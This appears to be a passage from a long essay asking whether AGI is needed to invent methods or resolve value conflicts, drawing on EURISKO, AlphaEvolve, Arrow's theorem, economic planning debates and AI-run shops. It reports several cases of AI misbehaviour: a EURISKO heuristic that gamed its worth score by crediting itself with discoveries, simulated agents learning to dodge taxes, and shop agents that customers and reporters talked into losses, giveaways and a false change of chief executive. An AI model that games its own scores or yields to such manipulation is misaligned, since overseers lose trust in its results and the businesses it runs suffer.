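Here h is the average number of settings that people have to choose to use the system on one of the tasks, and h_max is the number they would choose for a specialist tuned by hand. ρ (rho) is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and the system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is (1 − 0.1) × 0.95 = 0.855. Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that engineers could game it by moving their choices to an earlier stage. His book is a theoretical argument without experiments.

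The definition gives odd results for both thermostats and language models. A thermostat responds to a cold evening without human help, so it seems not to count as narrow, unless turning on the heating isn't a change in behaviour. A language model does count as narrow, because people have to prompt it. But a baker who starts making rolls because the manager asked for them has not been reprogrammed, since the manager only said what to make and the baker worked out how. A user who tells a model only what they want seems to be doing the same as the manager, whereas a user who spells out the method does some of the adapting for the model.

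Kriuk is right, though, that adaptivity and generality don't always occur together. Wang's definition of intelligence tends to link them because it also requires the tasks to be open-ended. A task whose methods keep changing requires a system that adapts, but perhaps only within that task.

### A program that revised its own heuristics

Douglas Lenat began planning EURISKO in 1976 as a successor to AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to invent new concepts, but it could not invent heuristics for the new fields it reached. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how Lenat worked around this by storing every heuristic in the same format as any other concept, with labelled slots for its conditions, its actions and its worth. A heuristic could then modify other heuristics, or itself.

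One heuristic, for example, was to generalise anything that had often worked. EURISKO applied it to a second heuristic by replacing an "and" in the second one's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were too sweeping, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and recorded how well they worked.

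EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The game's rules filled more than a hundred pages. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and looked for differences between winner and loser that might explain the result. It turned each difference into a candidate design rule. If several of these rules were consistent with past battles, it built new fleets that followed one and broke the others.

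Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought fleets of about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had exploited, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast ships that had no armour. Many of its specific design rules had become useless or illegal, but a more general rule, to choose nearly extreme values, still worked.

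This is quite close to what changing methods would demand. But the rules changed between tournaments, when there was time for a new search, and Lenat set the program to work on the new rules. He had entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. After each night's run, he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. So EURISKO shows that a program can help replace its own rules, but it did this with a person, who has general intelligence, checking the results every morning.

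Much of the difficulty was in how the program stored its heuristics. At first each one consisted of large blocks of code, and small changes almost always produced nonsense. Over several years Lenat split the blocks into many specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, sees a main lesson of the project as the need for a program's representation of ideas to match their meaning closely. People also had to supply new concepts and starting heuristics for every new subject. According to the LessWrong forum's wiki, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts.

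EURISKO also needed a way to try things out. It tested its fleets in simulated battles, where losing had no real consequences, so it could spend 1,300 hours of computing time on failures. Lenat points out that a simulator limits what a program can discover. A program using one based on Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

In the strangest failure, one new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team eventually found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because heuristics could change any part of the program, they could also have changed any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to put a small part of the code where no heuristic could alter it. A system that replaces its own rules apparently needs at least its standard for judging new rules to stay fixed.

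### Language models as authors of heuristics

Language models have made EURISKO's storage problem much less serious. They were trained on a great deal of human code, so the changes they suggest usually make some sense, and nobody has to divide each heuristic into slots first. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system that uses them this way. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of labour in which the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?"

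The user supplies a complete program, which can be very simple, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. Language models then generate changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs each new program, usually on easy tests before hard ones, adds the promising ones to the database, and repeats the process. Like EURISKO, it relies on variation and selection, but its language models can revise hundreds of lines at once.

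In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also wrote a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which freed 0.7% more computing power, according to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*.

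More recently, the system has produced new methods as well as answers. In March 2026 it raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network can be before certain patterns become unavoidable. Znews' *Google gây sốc* reports that each bound rose by only one, though some of the old bounds had stood for 20 years, and that AlphaEvolve produced four different families of search algorithm for the work. The title of *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) casts doubt on how much the evolutionary procedure adds.

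In November 2026 Google reported that teams of agents based on its Gemini 4 models had looked for quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources. The teams worked independently and exchanged ideas at a virtual conference every four hours, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). By Google's own figures, they cut the estimated resources for a nuclear fusion calculation by a factor of 11.8, and the reductions across all five problems ranged from 2.49 to 290 times (Exame, *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo*, 2026). No existing quantum computer can run these circuits, so the agents also had to write mathematical proofs that their programs worked, which the proof checker Lean verified.

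All of this depends on a score that people chose beforehand. Novikov and colleagues call the need for automatic scoring a limitation because it rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a human programmer likewise first provides instructions, sample code and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve has been on general sale since July 2026, according to an update by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), and customers still have to specify what counts as better.

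Such a system may also stop inventing rules once the real task begins. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026) describes a language model that evolves strategies for scheduling jobs as they arrive. It scores each strategy by how late the jobs finish, giving important jobs more weight. The best strategy is then frozen, and during use the system updates only a record that corrects its forecasts, so like the bakery program, it adjusts numbers within a fixed rule. Keeping what it learned on the job would require continual learning, which current models still do poorly.

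Researchers are also handing over more of the search to AI systems. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), engineers designed the search procedure in most earlier systems, and it stayed the same throughout. One 2026 system rewrites its own procedure, but only when a fixed progress monitor triggers the change. AgentDiscover lets an agent write its own tools and run experiments before submitting a solution. Eventually, a system might need nothing from people except the score.

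Choosing that score can mean trading one good against another. For the fusion calculation, Google's researchers multiplied the number of quantum bits by the number of operations of a resource-intensive type. That product fell by a factor of 11.8. The bits fell from 5,650 to 4,338, so the operations must have fallen about ninefold. By this measure, halving the bits counts as much as halving the operations. Engineers who expect to be short of bits might disagree with that weighting, but they can probably settle the disagreement by discussing which machines they will build. People who want different things from a policy may have no similar way to settle theirs.

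### Three groups and three policies

Suppose a town owns one empty plot and can use it for flats (A), a bus depot (B) or a park (C). Three groups of equal size rank the options differently.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | A (flats) | B (depot) | C (park) |
| Commuters | B (depot) | C (park) | A (flats) |
| Neighbours | C (park) | A (flats) | B (depot) |

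Renters and neighbours prefer flats to a depot, renters and commuters prefer a depot to a park, and commuters and neighbours prefer a park to flats. Whatever the town builds, two-thirds of its people would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

The council could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between flats and the depot, flats win but then lose to the park, so the town gets the park. Starting with the depot against the park gives the town flats, and starting with the park against flats gives it the depot. Whoever sets the order chooses the result, even though everyone votes honestly and the votes are counted correctly.

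The same pattern sometimes arose in EURISKO, when fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The program kept all the design rules involved, lowered their worth a little and tried a very different fleet. It could do so because a tournament would eventually decide what counted as success, but the town has no equivalent test.

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is a limit to what any such rule can do. Take a finite group of at least two people and at least three options. Each person i has a ranking R_i, which may include ties. It has to be complete, so that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, so that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A rule F turns these rankings into one ranking for the whole group, which must also be complete and transitive:

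$$R = F(R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_n)$$

In the standard version of the theorem, from 1963, the rule should meet four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: F produces a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone ranks X strictly above Y, the group ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
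- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others prefer.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails because the three rankings for the plot produce a cycle, which is not a transitive ranking. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second always produces a ranking, but it breaks independence. In the example, each option gets three points. If the commuters change their order from depot, park, flats to depot, flats, park, then flats get four points and the depot still gets three. Flats now rank above the depot, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

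Groups can still make decisions despite the theorem. If three voters each pick one of the six strict rankings at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6%. In a 2014 review of studies covering 265 real elections, Adrian Van Deemen found cycles in about 9%. But values can conflict without a cycle. If the renters had two-thirds of the votes, flats would win, but the neighbours could still ask why a majority should decide what happens next to their homes.

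Arrow's framework also uses only rankings, so it leaves out how strongly people feel. If the groups agreed to measure every benefit and loss on one scale, a program could add them up for each option and choose the option with the highest total. But the groups would have to agree on how many minutes of a commuter's time are worth a neighbour's view of some trees. If they did, the condition of conflicting values would no longer hold.

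More intelligence doesn't get rid of the conflict, because the example already assumes that everyone's preferences are known exactly. A machine with perfect information would find the same cycle. It could explain what each voting rule would do and might well recommend one. The commuters could accept that it was far better at this than the council and still ask who gave it the right to choose. Towns settle that question of authority through laws, elections and courts.

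### Problems that people cannot agree how to state

The plot is an unusually simple case because everyone agrees on what the three options are. In their 1973 article *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber used the term "wicked problems" for those in which people disagree even about what the problem is. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or winning at chess, where it is clear what the task is and when it is done.

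Rittel and Webber used poverty as an example. One person may explain it by low wages, another by poor schooling and a third by bad health, and each explanation implies a remedy. They concluded that a planner cannot first define such a problem neutrally and then solve it. They listed ten features of wicked problems, including that the problem has no clear end point and that solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Every attempt also has consequences that people cannot easily undo, so a city can't build a motorway just to see whether it works.

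These features remove the fixed score that EURISKO and AlphaEvolve depend on, along with the chance to fail without serious consequences. This makes the two conditions harder to meet together than separately. The systems that are best at replacing their own methods test thousands of candidates against an agreed measure, and when values conflict there is no agreed measure. An engineer could supply one, but that would settle the dispute in favour of whoever likes that measure.

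John Alford and Brian Head argued in 2017 that people use "wicked" too freely, and that problems vary by degree in how complex they are and how much the people involved disagree. This seems right. Much of the work on a wicked problem is also quite tame. For example, a program can forecast how many people a bus depot would serve even if nobody agrees on what the land should be used for.

### Can a capable system find a compromise?

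A good mediator usually starts by looking for an option nobody has thought of, rather than by choosing a voting rule, and intelligence does help with that search. Suppose an AI proposes a fourth use of the plot (D), with fewer flats, a bus stop and a small garden, and every group ranks it second. Commuters and neighbours prefer D to flats, renters and neighbours prefer it to the depot, and renters and commuters prefer it to the park. D beats each of the original options by two to one, so the cycle among them no longer matters. Arrow's theorem applies to a fixed set of options, so it doesn't rule out adding better ones.

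Discussion can also help. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, say from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point. The original plot dispute cannot fit on such a line, because each option is somebody's last choice. Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's rankings came closer to this pattern after they discussed an issue in organised groups, especially one they hadn't thought much about before.

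The best-known test of an AI mediator is a 2024 study in *Science* by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The participants criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements incorporated minority criticisms while keeping to the majority's position.

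This is real evidence that AI can help people find common ground, though 56% is a modest lead and the participants had little at stake. Agreeing with a paragraph about housing is much easier than accepting a depot outside one's window. The system chooses between drafts by combining the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method. The researchers chose this rule, the questions and the participants. That is reasonable for an experiment, but for a binding decision somebody would need the authority to make those choices.

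When a system asks people for their preferences, they can sometimes get a better result by misstating them. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this is true of every voting rule that picks one winner without using chance, unless the same person's first choice always wins. Their proofs assume that voters may rank the options in any order and that at least three options can win. An AI that knew people well might catch some of them misstating their preferences, but it would then have to overrule what they said they wanted, and it would need authority for that too.

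### Three questions for any task

The two conditions can now be turned into questions about a particular task.

1. What can fixed methods already compute?
2. What is left to people, and why?
3. For what is left, would a general system be necessary, sufficient or neither?

Whether better AI could take over a task depends partly on why people still do it. They may do it because nobody has found a method, because the methods change faster than engineers can rewrite them, or because they have the right to decide. Better AI might take over the work in the first two cases. In the third, it can advise, but it can make the decision only if people give it that authority.

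For the third question, the evidence that a general system is necessary usually comes from how well the best narrow attempts have done and why they failed. A general system is sufficient if it could finish the job given enough data, equipment and time, without anyone having to settle a dispute about the goal.

Fixed methods had already produced a poor answer for the Traveller tournament. The game's designers had built a detailed mathematical model, and its solution was a fleet of about 20 giant ships. Lenat still had to describe the game to EURISKO and judge the program's new rules. A general system that could do both would probably have been sufficient, since everyone agreed on what winning meant. It is less clear that a general system was necessary, because a narrower program with a better way of checking its rules might have managed without Lenat.

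For the town's plot, a very simple program can count votes under any rule, and ordinary forecasting software can estimate rents and bus journeys. A general system might find a compromise that everyone had missed, but so might a planner with a narrow design tool. If no compromise exists, somebody still has to decide which group loses. A general system is then neither necessary nor sufficient, because the town lacks an accepted way to make that decision.

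## Would planning a national economy require AGI?

A national planner faces something like the town's dispute over its empty plot, but for millions of products at once, because steel used in a bridge can't also be used in a tractor. The planner also has to make the quantities add up, which a simple program can do if somebody supplies the figures.

### The planner's calculation

Suppose an economy has two industries, power and metal, and each uses some of both products. The figures are invented.

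| | To make 1 unit of power | To make 1 unit of metal |
|---|---|---|
| Power used | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Metal used | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Households want 60 units of power and 30 of metal. The industries have to make more than this, because making those amounts uses up 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 21 units of power and 0.4 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 27 units of metal. Making that extra 21 and 27 uses up another 12.3 units of power and 11.1 of metal, and each further round is about half the size of the one before.

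Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, finds the totals without going through the rounds. If x₁ is the total output of power and x₂ the total output of metal, then:

$$x_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 60$$
$$x_2 = 0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 30$$

The solution is 105 units of power and 80 of metal. The industries use 45 units of the power (21 + 24) and 50 of the metal (42 + 8), which leaves the 60 units of power and 30 of metal that households want. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) writes the same equations for any number of industries as x = Ax + d, where x is total output, A is the table of inputs and d is what households want.

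These equations only work out what a given list of goods requires. They don't help to choose the list, or to choose between coal and dams as a source of power. Linear programming does both, provided that someone has put a value on each product. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised it in 1939 after the plywood industry asked him to help plan its production, according to C4SS, an anarchist think tank. In symbols, the planner looks for

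$$\max_{y} \; v \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Cy \le b$$

Here y is the list of quantities to make, v is the value of one unit of each product, C is how much of each resource one unit of each product uses, and b is how much of each resource is available.

For example, suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour and 90 planks. A table takes 4 hours and 2 planks, and a chair takes 2 hours and 3 planks. If a table is worth 5 and a chair 4, the best plan is 15 tables and 20 chairs, worth 155. The method also gives a *shadow price* for each resource, which is how much more value the workshop could produce with one more unit of it. An extra hour is worth 0.875 and an extra plank 0.75, so the workshop should prefer the hour. But the program can't determine what a table is worth, and if someone values it at 9 instead of 5, the best plan becomes 25 tables and no chairs.

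### A thousand years per plan

Linear programs take much longer to solve as they grow. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the Carnegie Mellon statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how long it would take to compute a plan for the whole Soviet economy. The estimate uses the best general guarantee known at the time, under which the number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5. A thousand times as many variables would therefore take about 30 billion times as long.

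The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, by the economist Alec Nove's count. A national plan has to treat the same product in two places as two products, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With only a thousand locations, the plan would have 12 billion variables. When Shalizi did this calculation, good commercial software could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi generously reduced that to one second, but computing time grows much faster than the number of variables, so one plan would still take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

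Kantorovich's followers hoped to avoid this by calculating only the shadow prices and letting factories trade at those prices. Shalizi replies that, as far as anyone knows, finding the best prices is as hard as finding the best plan.

Several readers objected that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown that planning is feasible, with a method whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of products. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi answers that the method in Cockshott's 1990 paper solves equations like the ones for power and metal, after someone has already decided how much of everything to make and chosen one way of making it. A planner looking for the best plan would have to repeat that calculation many times. This seems right about the 1990 paper, though a government that only wanted a workable plan might be content with a few repetitions.

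The thousand-year figure is also a worst case, because it comes from a guarantee that covers every possible linear program, and real ones are often easier. Google researchers have since built a solver called PDLP, which gives slightly less exact answers and has solved some problems with billions of non-zero entries in days. A national plan would be larger, but Shalizi's figure is probably too high for today's software.

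Shalizi raises another difficulty that faster solvers don't remove. Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth unit costs as much to make as the first, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it is almost empty. No general method quickly solves large problems with such fixed costs. Airlines still schedule their flights every day, using programs that usually find good answers rather than perfect ones. Shalizi calls the difficulties a matter of "scale, not principle". Faster computers and better solvers, which are very narrow programs, would reduce them.

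### The calculation debate

In 1920, before there were computers, Ludwig von Mises began the argument about whether planning can work at all. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), he held that machines, land and factories can have genuine market prices only if private owners buy and sell them. Without such prices, a socialist planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one would know how much material each required, but not which cost society more.

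Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. Suppose the board sets the price of steel at 10, and factories order 120 tonnes while the mills make 100. The board raises the price to 11, some factories switch to other materials, and the board keeps adjusting the price until orders match output. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange added that a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", as quoted in the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*.

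Hayek (1945) had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the main problem was getting the figures to put into the equations, which nobody has in full, rather than solving them. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is going home half empty or which machine is hard to start on cold mornings. The people who know these things often can't put them into words, and the information may be out of date by the time a report reaches the planners. Hayek uses tin to show how prices help. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without needing to know why.

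In later work, Hayek argued that some of this knowledge does not exist until people compete. The Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched it in 1979 even though surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered that they wanted one only after they could buy it, so a planner could not have learned of this demand by surveying existing wants.

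This is the hardest part of Hayek's argument for a planner to answer, but the Walkman supports a slightly different conclusion from the Cosmos Institute's. Morita overruled his colleagues inside a large company, and the director of a state factory could have done the same. Someone had to be able to spend real resources on an idea most people thought bad, and customers had to be able to refuse to buy the result. Markets provide both conditions. A planner could try to provide them too, but only by letting people experiment outside the plan.

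*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations (2026)* claims to go further than Hayek. It turns Mises's problem into a formal question, whether an arbitrary economy has some allocation that achieves a given objective, and claims that no algorithm on a physical computer can always answer it. Even if the proof is sound, it only rules out an algorithm that works for every economy that fits the paper's axioms, and a planner needs an answer for just one. The result would also apply equally to an AGI and a narrow program, so it can't show that planning requires AGI.

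### Which obstacles would intelligence remove?

The debate mixes up at least four obstacles to planning: limited computing power, missing information, incentives and disputed goals. Greater intelligence would help much more with some of these than with others.

AGI could help with the computing. An AI that was good at mathematics might find faster ways to solve linear programs, as AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices. But once the method is known, an ordinary program can run it.

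Intelligence would also recover some of the missing information. Cameras and sensors can record which lorries are half empty, and a system can sometimes learn unspoken skills from examples. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, but cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving is mostly about seeing and moving, whereas a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something is interpreting a person. That difference is real, but the failed predictions about chess and translation are a reason to be careful about declaring a skill beyond machines. Intelligence could not recover knowledge that doesn't exist yet. A very intelligent planner might predict demand for the Walkman better than Sony's surveys did, but it would still have to make some and see who bought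 them.

Incentives are a harder problem. A factory manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's output has reason to understate what the factory can do. Economists have designed payment schemes, called Groves mechanisms, that make honesty the best policy under certain conditions, so Shalizi overstates a little when he writes that there is no good mathematical way of dealing with people who lie to planners. An AI could also compare a factory's reports with its electricity use. But the manager could use AI to work out which false reports would match that electricity use, so it isn't clear that the planner gains if both sides become more intelligent.

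Greater intelligence would help least with disputed goals. A linear program needs a value for every product in every place, and people disagree about these values. Arrow's theorem limits how well any voting rule can resolve such disagreements. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, such as more housing and fewer cars, but Shalizi points out that filling in the details also involves choices about values. An AI that knew everyone's preferences could fill in those details more faithfully than an official could, but it would still need a rule for weighing one person's wants against another's.

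Markets also involve this choice, because they give more weight to the wants of people with more money, which Shalizi considers an ugly set of values. When people disagree about goals, no calculation, by a planner or anyone else, can settle by itself what an economy should produce, so their disagreement is not an argument for markets in particular.

### What planners have tried

Soviet planners worked mostly with balance sheets, which listed where each product would come from and who would use it. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) calls the manual calculation "kind of a trainwreck". If planners raised the target for power, they had to raise the target for metal, and then the one for power again, as in the two-industry example. With thousands of balance sheets, nobody could work through all the rounds of changes by hand. The data were also poor. Said quotes a researcher who complained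 that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

Better calculation would not have fixed producers' incentives. When planners set a target for sheet steel in tonnes, for example, a mill could meet it more easily by making the sheets too thick. Even if a faster computer had added up the tonnes correctly, factories would still have received the wrong steel.

In 1962 the mathematician Victor Glushkov proposed a computer network for managing the whole economy, with a centre in Moscow, about 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones. The Cosmos Institute puts its cost at more than a trillion dollars in today's money and says the authorities balked at the price. The historian Benjamin Peters puts more of the blame on competing ministries that did not want to give up control of their information. Nobody built the full network, so the project's failure is weak evidence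 about whether the network would have worked.

Chile's socialist government built a smaller system, Project Cybersyn, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed in 1971. It collected daily figures from state factories by telex, and a program flagged any that were unusual. Factory managers had some time to deal with a problem before the system alerted their superiors. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where to send the trucks they still had. The coup of 1973 ended the project.

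Fernández Salguero describes Cybersyn as a feedback system that combined local data, selective alarms and human decisions. It did not try to calculate the best plan for Chile. The software was extremely narrow, and people did everything that required understanding. The project is a useful example of how much a simple program can contribute to running an economy, but it was too short and incomplete to show how well this would have worked in the long run.

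The most successful central planning has probably taken place inside companies. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a system generated each shop's orders. Managers at headquarters decided what every shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that the resulting network behaved like one centrally optimised warehouse.

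Walmart shows that narrow software can coordinate an enormous number of deliveries, and some socialists have taken it as proof that planning works on a national scale. But Walmart knows what its goods cost because it buys them at market prices, and it has one fairly clear objective, to make money. If it plans badly, its customers can go to another shop. A national planner would have neither outside prices nor a clear objective, and its customers couldn't shop elsewhere.

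### Does AI change Hayek's argument?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that sufficiently powerful AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can use, and it lets headquarters process more of that data. Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, such as those of a chain of cafés, and asks whether the company should own the cafés centrally or leave them to the managers. Central ownership produces more if

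$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

λ (lambda) is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés. α (alpha) is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. K is the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of.

Suppose there are ten cafés, α is 0.2 and headquarters can keep track of only five. Coordination would have to make effort about 2.5 times as valuable for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, 1.24 times is enough. Central ownership could still be better when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

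The paper also discusses opposing factors. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, messages take time to travel, and people may simply want humans to make some decisions. The paper suggests that these cases would cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improved.

The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that a model of companies supports conclusions about command economies. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he also points out that much of a company's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where staff may know far more than a café manager about marketing and supply chains. If AI gave the manager that knowledge, she might no longer need headquarters. The model can't determine which effect would be larger. It also assumes that everyone is trying to produce a surplus to divide among themselves, so the question of what an economy should produce doesn't arise.

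Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but denies that it refutes Hayek. Zou distinguishes prediction from discovery, and simulated prices from prices that people have paid with their own money. Zou also expects managers to game whatever measures the AI uses, and asks who would choose its objective. The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar point in July 2026, in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the economist Donald Boudreaux on his blog (DBx, 2026). It said central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because knowledge is local, tacit and fleeting. The company sells tools that let customers adapt models to their own work, so this argument also suits its business.

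Brynjolfsson and Hitzig seem right that AI lets one decision-maker know and process more, which makes larger planned organisations feasible. Hayek's defenders seem right that this doesn't supply knowledge that people can gain only by trying things out. Together, these claims suggest that AI would make planning work better in settled industries, such as electricity or bread, than in industries where people keep inventing things.

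### AI in simulated economies

Simulations let researchers compare planners and markets without risking a real economy. Fernández Salguero built one with 150 industries, 140 firms, random shocks and imperfect information about demand. The planner estimated demand, solved the input-output equations and gave priority to essential goods. In the first market, firms changed their output and prices in response to shortages. The second market also had stronger trading between places and protection against risk. The loss score combined eleven factors, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and corruption.

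| Average loss (lower is better) | Ten training worlds | Five test worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Market with extra trading | 0.268 | 0.270 |
| Basic market | 0.307 | 0.313 |

The planner won every time, but Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured it. The planner knew the table of inputs, which the market's firms did not use. The score for rights violations under the planner was fixed at zero. There were only 140 firms for 150 industries, so at least ten industries were bound to have none. In a typical simulated world, about 41% of industries had no firm, so the market could not supply their goods.

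This simulation represented innovation only as a penalty that grew under attack, so neither side could invent anything. The planner was a fixed set of rules, with nothing like general intelligence. The experiment therefore fits the view that a narrow program can plan well when products and methods don't change, but it doesn't test Hayek's harder point.

An earlier simulation by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce did let people's behaviour change in response to the planner. AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses, while another AI learned to set their taxes. The AI's taxes scored 16% higher than those set by a well-known formula from economics on the researchers' measure, which was equality multiplied by productivity. The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. A real population would have many more ways to avoid tax, and would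 also disagree about the researchers' measure.

### AI agents that ran shops

Running a shop is a much smaller job than planning an economy, but it involves real customers, who can lie. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop made up of a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic, the model had to choose the stock, set the prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling metal cubes at a loss.

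Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer models and better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. The experimenters also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, and weeks with a loss became rare. But the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive. Requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before answering customers helped more.

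The agents were still easy to fool. They nearly agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. The shopkeeper also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a staff member had become chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested the system got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

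In April 2026 Andon Labs went on to open a boutique in San Francisco, with a budget of $100,000 and an AI manager called Luna. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. Humans signed the lease and helped with permits. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, which sometimes left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent was $7,500 a month, so a human manager might have lost money there too.

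A café in Stockholm run by a Gemini model had similar trouble. In its first few weeks it took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the AI arranged electricity, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. But it sometimes ordered too much bread, sometimes ordered it too late, and bought 3,000 rubber gloves. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that it lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text it could process at once.

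In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields' system handled a job much like ordering the café's bread. It had a short list of products, good sales data and rules written by people, but it could not have applied for a permit. The café's AI could do both jobs, but it was worse at ordering bread. A sensible café would probably let the general model call an ordinary stock-control program.

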